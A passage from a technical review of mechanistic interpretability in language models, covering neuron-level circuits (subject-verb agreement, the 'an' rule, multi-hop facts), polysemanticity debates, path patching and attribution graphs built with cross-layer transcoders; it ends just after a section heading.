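Neurons are activations too, but researchers don't have to derive them from a layer's statistics, because the network's nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For several years most of the field preferred learned dictionaries such as SAEs because it considered too many neurons polysemantic. In late 2025 and 2026 several groups went back to neurons and found them much more useful than the field had assumed.

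Supporters of neurons claim that a single neuron has a single meaning and that a few neurons are enough to produce a behaviour. Some also claim that neurons are as good as SAE latents as units for explaining a model. None of these claims implies the others. Six neurons could produce the vowel rule even if each also had unrelated functions on other text. Processing an ordinary sentence could require a hundred thousand neurons even if each had one clear meaning. Neurons could also match SAE latents on some test without either being easy to understand.

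### Why neurons are a privileged basis

A basis is privileged when the architecture makes features more likely to align with its coordinates. For example, if two MLP neurons have values (1, −1) before the nonlinearity, ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the original pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the original coordinates are not interchangeable with rotated ones.

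The coordinates of the MLP block's output are arbitrary, like those of the residual stream that receives it, and they can make a small computation look large. Suppose one neuron is active and adds the vector (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) to the stream. One number describes this in the hidden layer, but all four output coordinates change, and in a real model thousands would. A researcher who counts output coordinates will conclude that a single neuron's computation involves nearly everything.

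Llama and many other recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's value is a product:

h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(z) = z·σ(z)

Here x is the residual-stream vector that the MLP receives, g and u are the neuron's two input weight vectors, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When g·x is strongly negative, the first factor is close to zero and the neuron is nearly off. Otherwise the second factor mostly decides the sign. A neuron can therefore take large positive or negative values, and when its value is negative it adds the opposite of its fixed vector. Researchers call the positive and negative ends its poles and often describe them separately.

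### Estimating each neuron's effect

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons at every token. Ablating them one at a time would take that many runs of the model, so researchers first estimate the effects from gradients. These measure how fast the output metric m changes with a neuron's value v.

The simplest estimate of a neuron's effect multiplies the gradient by the difference between the neuron's value on the real sentence and its value on a contrasting one. This estimate is inaccurate when the response is nonlinear. Suppose the response is m = ReLU(v − 1), where the neuron's value v is 2 on the real sentence and 0 on the contrasting one. The true effect is 1, but the gradient is 1 at v = 2, which gives an estimate of 2, and 0 at v = 0, which gives an estimate of 0.

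Integrated gradients averages the gradient over n steps between the two values:

IG(v) = Δv · (1/n) · Σ ∂m/∂v, measured at v′ + (i/n)·Δv for i = 1 to n

where v′ is the value on the contrasting sentence and Δv is the difference. In the example, half the steps have gradient 0 and half have gradient 1, so the estimate is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The drawback is that each step needs its own backward pass through the model, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

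RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass. It treats the model as linear for the given sentence by holding fixed the σ part of SiLU, the attention patterns and the divisor in each normalisation step. It then multiplies Δv by the gradient of this simplified model. Where two numbers are multiplied, as in a gated neuron, RelP also halves the gradient. For example, if the factors are 3 and 2, gradient times value gives 6 for each factor, or 12 in total. Halving gives 3 each, so the shares add up to the product, 6. These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, because the ablation tests that follow use the original model.

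### Subject–verb agreement with about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford University, used both methods to find out how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Their benchmark, from Marks and colleagues, contains four kinds of unfinished sentence. In the easiest kind, such as "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". In a harder kind, such as "The athlete that the managers like", it should choose "does" to agree with "athlete", even though the plural "managers" is nearer. Each sentence is paired with a version whose subject is switched between singular and plural.

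They scored every neuron on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, mean-ablated the rest, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. They counted a neuron at two token positions as two neurons. They repeated the procedure with the coordinates of the MLP outputs, the attention outputs and the residual stream, and with the latents of existing SAEs for the same three locations.

Circuits of neurons chosen by integrated gradients were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. Choosing neurons with RelP instead closed the remaining gap, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The hundredfold difference between neurons and MLP outputs undermines earlier comparisons in which SAEs beat the model's own units, because those comparisons used MLP outputs, whose coordinates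 are arbitrary. Neurons also kept their advantage over the other units when scored without the partner sentences, which matters because ordinary text doesn't come in matched pairs.

This is good evidence that a few neurons can be enough for a behaviour, but it has limits. The ablations removed only MLP neurons, so the attention heads still moved information about the subject to the verb's position. The metric compares only two forms of one verb, so a circuit that favours the correct form may get everything else about the sentence wrong. The circuit also has many more connections than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

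The evidence that neurons match SAEs comes from one grammatical task and a particular set of SAEs, though additional results on two Gemma 2 models support it. Where the scores are equal, neurons have the practical advantages of needing no extra training and leaving no reconstruction error, whereas a circuit of SAE latents often has to include an error term that nobody can interpret.

### From Dallas to Austin

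To test whether people can interpret the neurons, which agreement scores don't measure, Arora and colleagues used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A model can answer this in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found both steps in a different model. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse models trained to predict the outputs of MLPs in several later layers.

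On the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons in the chat-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Arora and colleagues read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons and picked out 23 with clear meanings. The 23 fell into six groups that matched the categories from the earlier work: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capital of another state.

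One neuron in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, had an effect across the whole set of questions. Scaling its activation, one of hundreds of thousands, was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

The case is weaker evidence that neurons in general have single meanings. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand because their descriptions made sense, and left out 234 others that also scored highly. Some of these descriptions only partly fit their group. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words that end in "un". Such neurons may contribute to the answer without standing for Dallas or Austin.

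### Searching for groups without choosing a task

In both experiments, people first picked a behaviour to study. Shilov and colleagues instead searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that recur across ordinary text. They call these groups communities. Their search had three stages and used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

They began by scoring every neuron at the last token of each prompt:

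score = | h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the token that the model considers most likely to come next. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

Next they built a graph in which each neuron is a node, and linked two neurons if they scored highly on the same prompts far more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Raw counts would be misleading because common neurons often coincide by chance. Two unrelated neurons that each score highly on 1 per cent of ten million prompts should both score highly on about 1,000 of them.

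A standard algorithm called Leiden then divided the graph into densely linked groups. Its resolution setting controls the size of the groups. Since no single setting suits every behaviour, the researchers ran the algorithm at six settings and pooled the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts.

Shilov and colleagues tested each group on new prompts, using zero ablation and KL divergence, because neurons found together may not act together. A group had to be both necessary (removing it gave a divergence of at least 0.7) and sufficient (keeping only the group and the always-on neurons in its layers gave a divergence of at most 0.2). Removing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons also had to give a divergence of at least 0.7. Without this last test, any group would look sufficient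 in a layer that doesn't affect the output on that prompt.

### The six neurons behind "an"

The group that produces the vowel rule has six neurons, one in each of six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. On 8,000 random prompts that end in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. For example, it changed the model's first choice after "Diagnostic services play an" from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Keeping the original six, along with four always-on neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median divergence of only 0.053.

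The six neurons matter as a group, but none matters individually. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts where the group had passed the tests, removed all the other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones, and tried every subset of the six.

| Which of the six neurons remain | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
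| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Of the six neurons, the one in layer 14 restores the behaviour most on its own, yet removing it from the full group makes no noticeable difference. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting: each neuron pushes towards the same result with a different strength, and several combinations are strong enough to produce it. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them was involved.

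Another group copies a name from earlier in the prompt, such as "Delta" from the filename "Delta.exe". By contrast, removing a single neuron in layer 23 from this group raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much of the model's behaviour the groups cover

At least one group passed all three tests on 10.3 per cent of the held-out prompts. This figure counts a prompt as explained even if the group accounts for only one layer's contribution. Requiring the same group to account for at least four layers lowers the figure to 8.7 per cent, and requiring twelve lowers it to 3.3 per cent. Groups of 16 neurons or fewer still account for at least one layer's contribution on 6.7 per cent of prompts.

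To measure how much of this coverage could arise by chance, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, which keeps every group's size and layers the same. In a separate run built from one million prompts, the real groups covered 9.94 per cent and the shuffled ones 2.91 per cent. The difference is large, but the shuffled groups' coverage shows that a group can pass the tests on a few prompts without being a real unit. The evidence for the "an" group is stronger because it passed on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which end in the article "an".

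Most of the groups do fairly simple things. A language model sorted more than 5,000 of them by function and classified 42 per cent as handling common phrases such as "each other" and another 20 per cent as suppressing a particular word. Grammar accounted for only 3 per cent of the groups but 15 per cent of the prompts they explain, because rules like agreement apply so often. Retrieval and computation together made up 4 per cent of groups and 3 per cent of prompts.

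The arithmetic groups are still among the most interesting, because they show small sets of neurons doing something like calculation. Removing one group of 42 neurons changes the model's answer to "799 = 17 x" from the correct 47 to 43. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, had already identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that add in base 10. The model uses them for plain sums and also for questions about hours, months and weekdays, even though months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7. Each of the 28 neurons responds periodically to numbers, and the period varies between neurons. One with period 10 would respond alike to 3, 13 and 23, and so track the last digit. To check their scoring, Shilov and colleagues took the 40 highest-scoring neurons in layer 18 on each kind of question. These included 17 of the 28 known neurons for sums and 14 of the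 15 relevant ones for weekdays.

Roughly nine prompts in ten remain unexplained. The behaviour on these prompts may depend on many neurons, or the search may have missed a small group. The search covers only the last token, so it can't find a mechanism in which some neurons detect "2" and "5" at their own positions and others add them later. It also leaves out the last two layers, where even single prompts seemed to rely on more neurons.

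### Whether one neuron means one thing

Researchers abandoned the neuron basis mainly because of polysemantic neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation of polysemanticity. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but nothing is in superposition, because the features are at right angles and don't outnumber the neurons.

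In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples of uninterpretable neurons. One example was the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the model's size and training data unchanged, made at least 99 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

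Cammarata proposes that the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and gradually adds related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this account, each addition makes sense given what the neuron already does, whereas under superposition the grouping is nearly arbitrary, because any two features that rarely occur together can share a neuron.

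Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These numbers are rough, and they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata calls the essay's thesis a working hypothesis.

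Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They determined what a neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouping the results into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

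Tigges and colleagues also tested whether short descriptions of neurons predict their activations. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "American politics" would rule out most of it. Simulating the neuron's value token by token is harder. Replacing strong activations with values simulated from the description undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

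A neuron can also respond to varied inputs but have a consistent effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on prompts about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. In what neurons add to the output, they found two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

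Even if neurons are readable, there may be too many of them for a short explanation. Tigges and colleagues found that zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replies that this leaves out an expert that is active on every token. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under the same rule.

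inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number per token grows from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't contradict the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, because choosing between "is" and "are" is a much smaller task than preserving the whole prediction on ordinary text. Nor does it test Cammarata's 90 per cent, which concerns what neurons mean and not how many a token needs. It does suggest that a complete account of even one token would be very long in any large model.

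Neurons compare fairly well with trained methods for detecting harmful text and steering models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did.

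### Activations chosen by their effect

Most of these studies did more than interpret activations in isolation, so the success of neurons doesn't necessarily refute the case against doing that. Arora and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues chose neurons by how the output responds to them, then checked the choice by ablation.

Shilov and colleagues also tried choosing neurons by activation alone. In the one-million-prompt run, these groups covered between 2.5 and 2.7 per cent of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Gradients alone gave 6.31 per cent, and activation times gradient gave the 9.94 per cent reported above. This is some of the most direct evidence that activation statistics poorly predict which parts of a model work together. The result is compatible with the finding that a model can work without its weakest activations, since the few neurons that matter for a prediction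 can be among the hundreds of strongest in a layer even if activation strength alone doesn't identify them.

Explanations based on neurons also need weights. In the earlier example of a network that computes x² from three neurons, searching for neurons by their effect would correctly return all three. But none of them equals x², and only their output weights of 1, 2 and 2 show how they combine. Feucht and colleagues likewise used output weights to pick out the addition neurons.

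Overlap between groups is a harder problem. In the critics' imagined MLP, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions with ten neurons each, so the average neuron serves 20 functions. The community search puts each neuron in only one group at each of six resolutions, so a neuron can belong to at most six groups. If Cammarata is right about how many neurons have one main function, such heavy sharing should be rare in real models. The unexplained prompts can't show whether the groups overlap too much or don't exist, because the search fails in the same way in both cases.

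## Paths through the network

A list of the six neurons behind "an" doesn't show how each one affects the output. A neuron could raise the logits of vowel-initial words directly, change what a later neuron does, or both. To find out which, a researcher has to trace paths through the network.

Any transformer can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are the input, the output and the components in between, which can be whole attention heads and MLPs or smaller parts such as neurons and latents. An edge runs from one component's output to a later component's input. Because all components add to the same residual stream, a component can have an edge to a component in any later layer. A path is a chain of edges from input to output.

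### Node, edge and path effects

Nodes, edges and paths can give different answers even in a tiny network. Suppose the residual stream is a single number x, and each of two layers multiplies the stream by a weight and adds the result back. The output is

(1 + w₂)(1 + w₁)x = x + w₁x + w₂x + w₂w₁x

If x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −0.5, layer 1 adds 2 to the stream, making it 3, and layer 2 adds −1.5, so the output is 1.5. The four terms on the right are the four paths. The path that skips both layers contributes 1, the path through layer 1 alone contributes 2, the path through layer 2 alone contributes −0.5, and the path through both contributes −1.

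| What the researcher removes | Paths lost | New output | Effect of the removed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node: layer 1 | 2 and −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Edge: layer 1 to output | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Edge: layer 1 to layer 2 | −1 | 2.5 | −1 |
| Edge: layer 2 to output | −0.5 and −1 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Path: input to layer 2 to output | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

Ablating layer 1 lowers the output by 1. This is the sum of a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1, which arises because layer 2 subtracts half of its input. If w₂ were −1, the two effects would cancel, and ablating layer 1 would not change the output. The node effect correctly predicts the result of removing the layer but can't explain it. Edges give more detail, but one edge can still carry several paths, as the edge from layer 2 to the output does here.

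### Path expansion and path patching

Multiplying out the brackets is a simple case of path expansion, which Elhage and colleagues applied in 2021 to transformers that have attention heads but no MLPs. Matrices take the place of w₁ and w₂. In a one-layer model, the logits at position d are

W_U W_E t(d) + Σ A_h(d, s) · W_U W_OV,h W_E t(s)

with the sum running over every head h and every position s up to d. Here t(s) stands for the token at position s, W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. W_OV,h is the product of head h's value and output matrices, and A_h(d, s) is the proportion that the head gives to position s. The first term is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each remaining term is a path through one head.

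A two-layer model also has paths that pass through two heads, one in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because it moves information as a single head would, with an attention pattern equal to the product of the two heads' patterns. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, the number of triples with the cube, and the total number of paths exponentially. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or nearly 10¹⁷, paths over 12 layers, before counting the choice of token positions. By comparison, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 with about 32,500 edges.

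Elhage and colleagues test paths in groups by length, because 10¹⁷ paths are too many to test one by one. They run the model once to record its attention patterns, which they keep fixed in every later run. In the second run they save each head's output but add nothing to the stream, so only the direct path reaches the logits. In each run after that, they add the outputs saved in the previous run, which brings in the paths through one more head. In the two-layer example above, the successive outputs would be 1, 2.5 and 1.5. In a small two-layer language model, the paths through two heads improved predictions only slightly, but Elhage and colleagues expect such paths to matter more in larger models.

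Path patching isolates the effect of a single path. Wang and colleagues used it in 2022 to work out how GPT-2 Small completes the sentences about Mary and John. The researcher records every component's output on the original input and on an altered one. In a third run, the first component on the path passes its altered output to the second component only, and everything else receives the original values. The second component's new output then goes only to the third, and so on until the path reaches the network's output. In the example, an altered input of x = 0 makes layer 1 output 0 instead of 2. If only layer 2 receives this 0, it adds −0.5 instead of −1.5, and the network's output rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The path through both layers therefore contributes −1 to the original output.

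### What nonlinearity and normalisation break

The effects of separate paths add up to the total effect only when every step is linear. Suppose layer 2 instead adds ReLU(s − 2), where s is the stream it receives. With x = 1 and layer 1 adding 2, s is 3 and layer 2 adds 1. If x doesn't reach layer 2 directly, s is 2 and the layer adds 0. If layer 1's contribution doesn't reach it, s is 1 and the layer again adds 0. Each route therefore seems to account for layer 2's whole output of 1, so their apparent effects add up to 2.

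Normalisation makes every contribution depend on all the others. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) to the residual stream, another writes (0, 4), and the model divides the total by its length, 5. The first component's contribution becomes (0.6, 0). Without the second component, the length would be 3 and the first component's contribution would be (1, 0), even though its output is the same in both cases.

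Researchers avoid both problems by replacing the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same result on one particular input. In the ReLU example, s is above 2, so ReLU(s − 2) can be replaced with s − 2. The input then contributes 1, layer 1 contributes 2 and the constant contributes −2, which add up to the correct total of 1. In the normalisation example, researchers keep the divisor at 5. They also hold attention patterns constant, which makes the logits of an attention-only model a linear function of its tokens. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to score neurons, relies on the same simplifications.

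The frozen model matches the real one on the input it was frozen on, but it can be wrong on any other input. With x = 0.5, for example, s is 1.5 and the real layer adds 0, but the frozen layer adds −0.5. The frozen model also mispredicts interventions on the original input. Removing layer 1's contribution makes the frozen layer add −1, while the real one adds 0.

### Building an attribution graph

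MLPs are the hardest part to freeze usefully, because each one contains thousands of nonlinear neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, deal with this by replacing the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents stand in for the neurons. Each latent takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

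f(i) = JumpReLU(W_enc(i) x(i))

ŷ(i) = W_dec(1→i) f(1) + W_dec(2→i) f(2) + … + W_dec(i→i) f(i)

Here x(i) is the residual stream entering the MLP in layer i, f(i) holds the latents of that layer, and ŷ(i) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with an SAE, training penalises both prediction errors and active latents. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million latents, with about 235 active on an average token.

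Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths because their latents can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen latents activated more Copenhagen latents. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with latents in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may misrepresent the model, because Copenhagen and Denmark latents seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer and the graph can't show that.

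Ameisen and colleagues next make the replacement's outputs exactly match the original model's on one prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and at each layer and token they add an error node, a constant vector equal to the transcoder's error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the error nodes make up for everything the transcoders fail to capture, so the match isn't evidence for the explanation.

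The remaining links between latents are linear, so the effect of a source latent s on a target latent t is

A(s→t) = f_s · w(s→t)

where f_s is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up every route from s to t through attention heads and the residual stream. Suppose a latent on an earlier token has the value 4. One head gives that token a proportion of 0.5 and carries the latent's direction to the target with a strength of 0.9. Another gives it 0.25 and carries it with a strength of −0.4. The effect is 4 × (0.45 − 0.10) = 1.4. Each edge in this graph is therefore a bundle of paths through the attention heads, and routes of opposite sign can cancel inside it, as layer 1's two paths partly did in the first example. A latent's total input, before JumpReLU, is the sum of its incoming edges.

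Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. If A is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers all paths with two edges, A³ all those with three, and a single matrix inversion totals them without listing any. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the logits, which removes about nine nodes in ten. Because of the absolute values, paths that cancel in the model still count as important.

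A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so the researchers sort latents with similar roles into groups by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes clustering the nodes automatically to reduce the labour of labelling them. Finally, the researchers test the graph by changing groups of latents in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

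### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=" shows several parallel routes. On one route, latents for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "_6 + _9" latent, which promotes answers ending in 5. Other routes carry the approximate size of the two numbers and narrow the answer to around 92. Together, the last digit and the approximate size determine the answer, 95.

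Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting groups of latents to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the "ends in 6" group weakened the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the 9 had replaced the missing 6. By the same reasoning, suppressing the "ends in 9" group should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the division into two kinds of route, but the account of the last digit isn't precise enough to predict every answer.

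In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that the model also uses more than one route to answer the Dallas question from the previous section, with a shortcut working alongside the two-step route through "Texas". To test the "Texas" step, they suppressed its latents and activated the "California" latents from a matching question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This swap shows that "Texas" matters, as a node-by-node ablation could have, and also that later steps use the state to find its capital.

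Such cases are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues give a rough estimate that attribution graphs provided what they considered satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### How closely the graphs match the model

The replacement for an 18-layer research model, run without error nodes or frozen attention, predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. The set left out easy prompts where the original model was at least 80 per cent confident.

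A better test is whether the graph predicts the effects of interventions. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each latent and measured how much the later latents changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influence scores, so the graphs contain information about cause and effect. One layer after an intervention, activations in the replacement model and the original shifted in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over later layers, making predictions less reliable. The predicted size of an effect could also be badly wrong, perhaps because the normalisation divisors were frozen.

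Some of the confirmations are also easier to get than they look. Changing a latent nearly always has the predicted direct effect on the next one, because the same fixed weights determine both the prediction and the result. It is more informative to test whether the second latent then affects a third, and then the output. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed during these tests, usually chose the layer at which an intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push latents well below zero to change the answer. Swapping Texas for California is more convincing because it changes the model's answer to a specific alternative.

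Error nodes cause another kind of failure, because they send input to other nodes but receive none, so a path traced back to one of them stops there. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Small errors also add up along a path. If each of three successive nodes gets 80 per cent of its input from latents and 20 per cent from error nodes, only 51 per cent (0.8³) of the output's input can be traced back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this share the replacement score. Their "completeness score" instead averages the share at each node, which would be 0.8 here. A high score is good, unlike with completeness as defined earlier. On one patent text, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, against 0.78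 and 0.37 for separate transcoders.

Better training has reduced these errors only modestly. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, fix the total number of active latents per token across the whole model and let training distribute them among the layers. On Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, the middle layers received the most. With 360 active latents per token, the transcoder left 27.1 per cent of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6 per cent when every layer had the same number. A standard JumpReLU transcoder left 32.2 per cent unexplained with 452 latents. The new design also improved both graph scores, but more than a quarter of the variance still goes into error nodes.

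As with SAEs, accurate reconstruction alone wouldn't show that a transcoder's latents reflect how the model works. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found many latents whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In late layers, these latents accounted for around half of all latent activity. The other latents varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's local behaviour less well, so a path through one of them may reflect how the transcoder was trained rather than how the model works.

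Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from the strongest neurons, followed by a small trained correction. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of transcoders, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases, which almost never had a dedicated neuron. The choice of nodes therefore affects which paths a researcher finds.

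### When the crux is attention

An attribution graph built with attention frozen shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. This is correct but unhelpful, because it doesn't explain how the model picked out "Sally" from the earlier words. Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but leaves out how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes many of their graphs essentially useless.

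Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to explain attention scores through pairs of latents. They first had to find out which heads carried each edge, but the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two latents. They therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer and can't pass through a chain of heads. This let them calculate each head's share. However, effects through the MLPs are no longer linear with this method, so the edges may describe only the prompt being studied. The new graphs revealed "correct answer" latents that helped direct attention in the multiple-choice question, but error nodes hid how the model had computed them.

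Another approach is to change the model. In ordinary models, dozens of attention components can contribute to one edge. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and OLMo-7B further to switch off as many links between tokens as possible with little loss of accuracy. Only 0.22 per cent of the links remained active in GPT-2, whose prediction loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50, and 0.44 per cent in OLMo, whose loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Having so few links made it much easier to tell which heads produced an edge. But the resulting graphs explain the retrained model, and the original may have used different routes to reach the same answers.

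### From one prompt to others

An attribution graph accounts exactly for one output on one prompt, but its paths may not recur on other prompts. The part of an edge that runs straight through the residual stream has a fixed weight, while the part that runs through attention depends on the attention patterns for that prompt. The active latents also change between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Individual latents also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. Twelve graphs could therefore show twelve different sets of latents leading to the same word, even if the model has a common mechanism for producing it.

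The graphs also leave out inactive latents, although their inactivity can matter. Recognising a familiar name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" latents, so a graph of a question about Michael Jordan wouldn't show them by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing that question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". A researcher may therefore need to compare prompts to see a path that works by switching latents off.

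Arithmetic provides the best evidence that paths found on one input can carry over to others. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept the latents that were active on at least ten of them, and examined the fixed weights between those latents. Most connections made sense, and they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. For example, latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed latents for answers ending in 5. It helped that the researchers could test every possible sum in this range, since they can't test every possible input in ordinary language. When they considered all kinds of text, many of the strongest fixed weights connected latents that were never active together in the text they examined, so those connections had no effect there.

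## Circuits, and whether a behaviour has only one

An attribution graph covers one prompt, while a circuit usually accounts for a behaviour across a set of prompts. A circuit can contain many paths, which split and merge between the input and the output. The circuit's edges show how its parts affect one another, which a list of important neurons leaves out.

Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the activations on every edge outside it with those from another prompt, so those edges still carry whatever information the two prompts share. A *sheaf* is a subgraph that performs the task even when every other edge is set to zero.

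### Finding a circuit by hand

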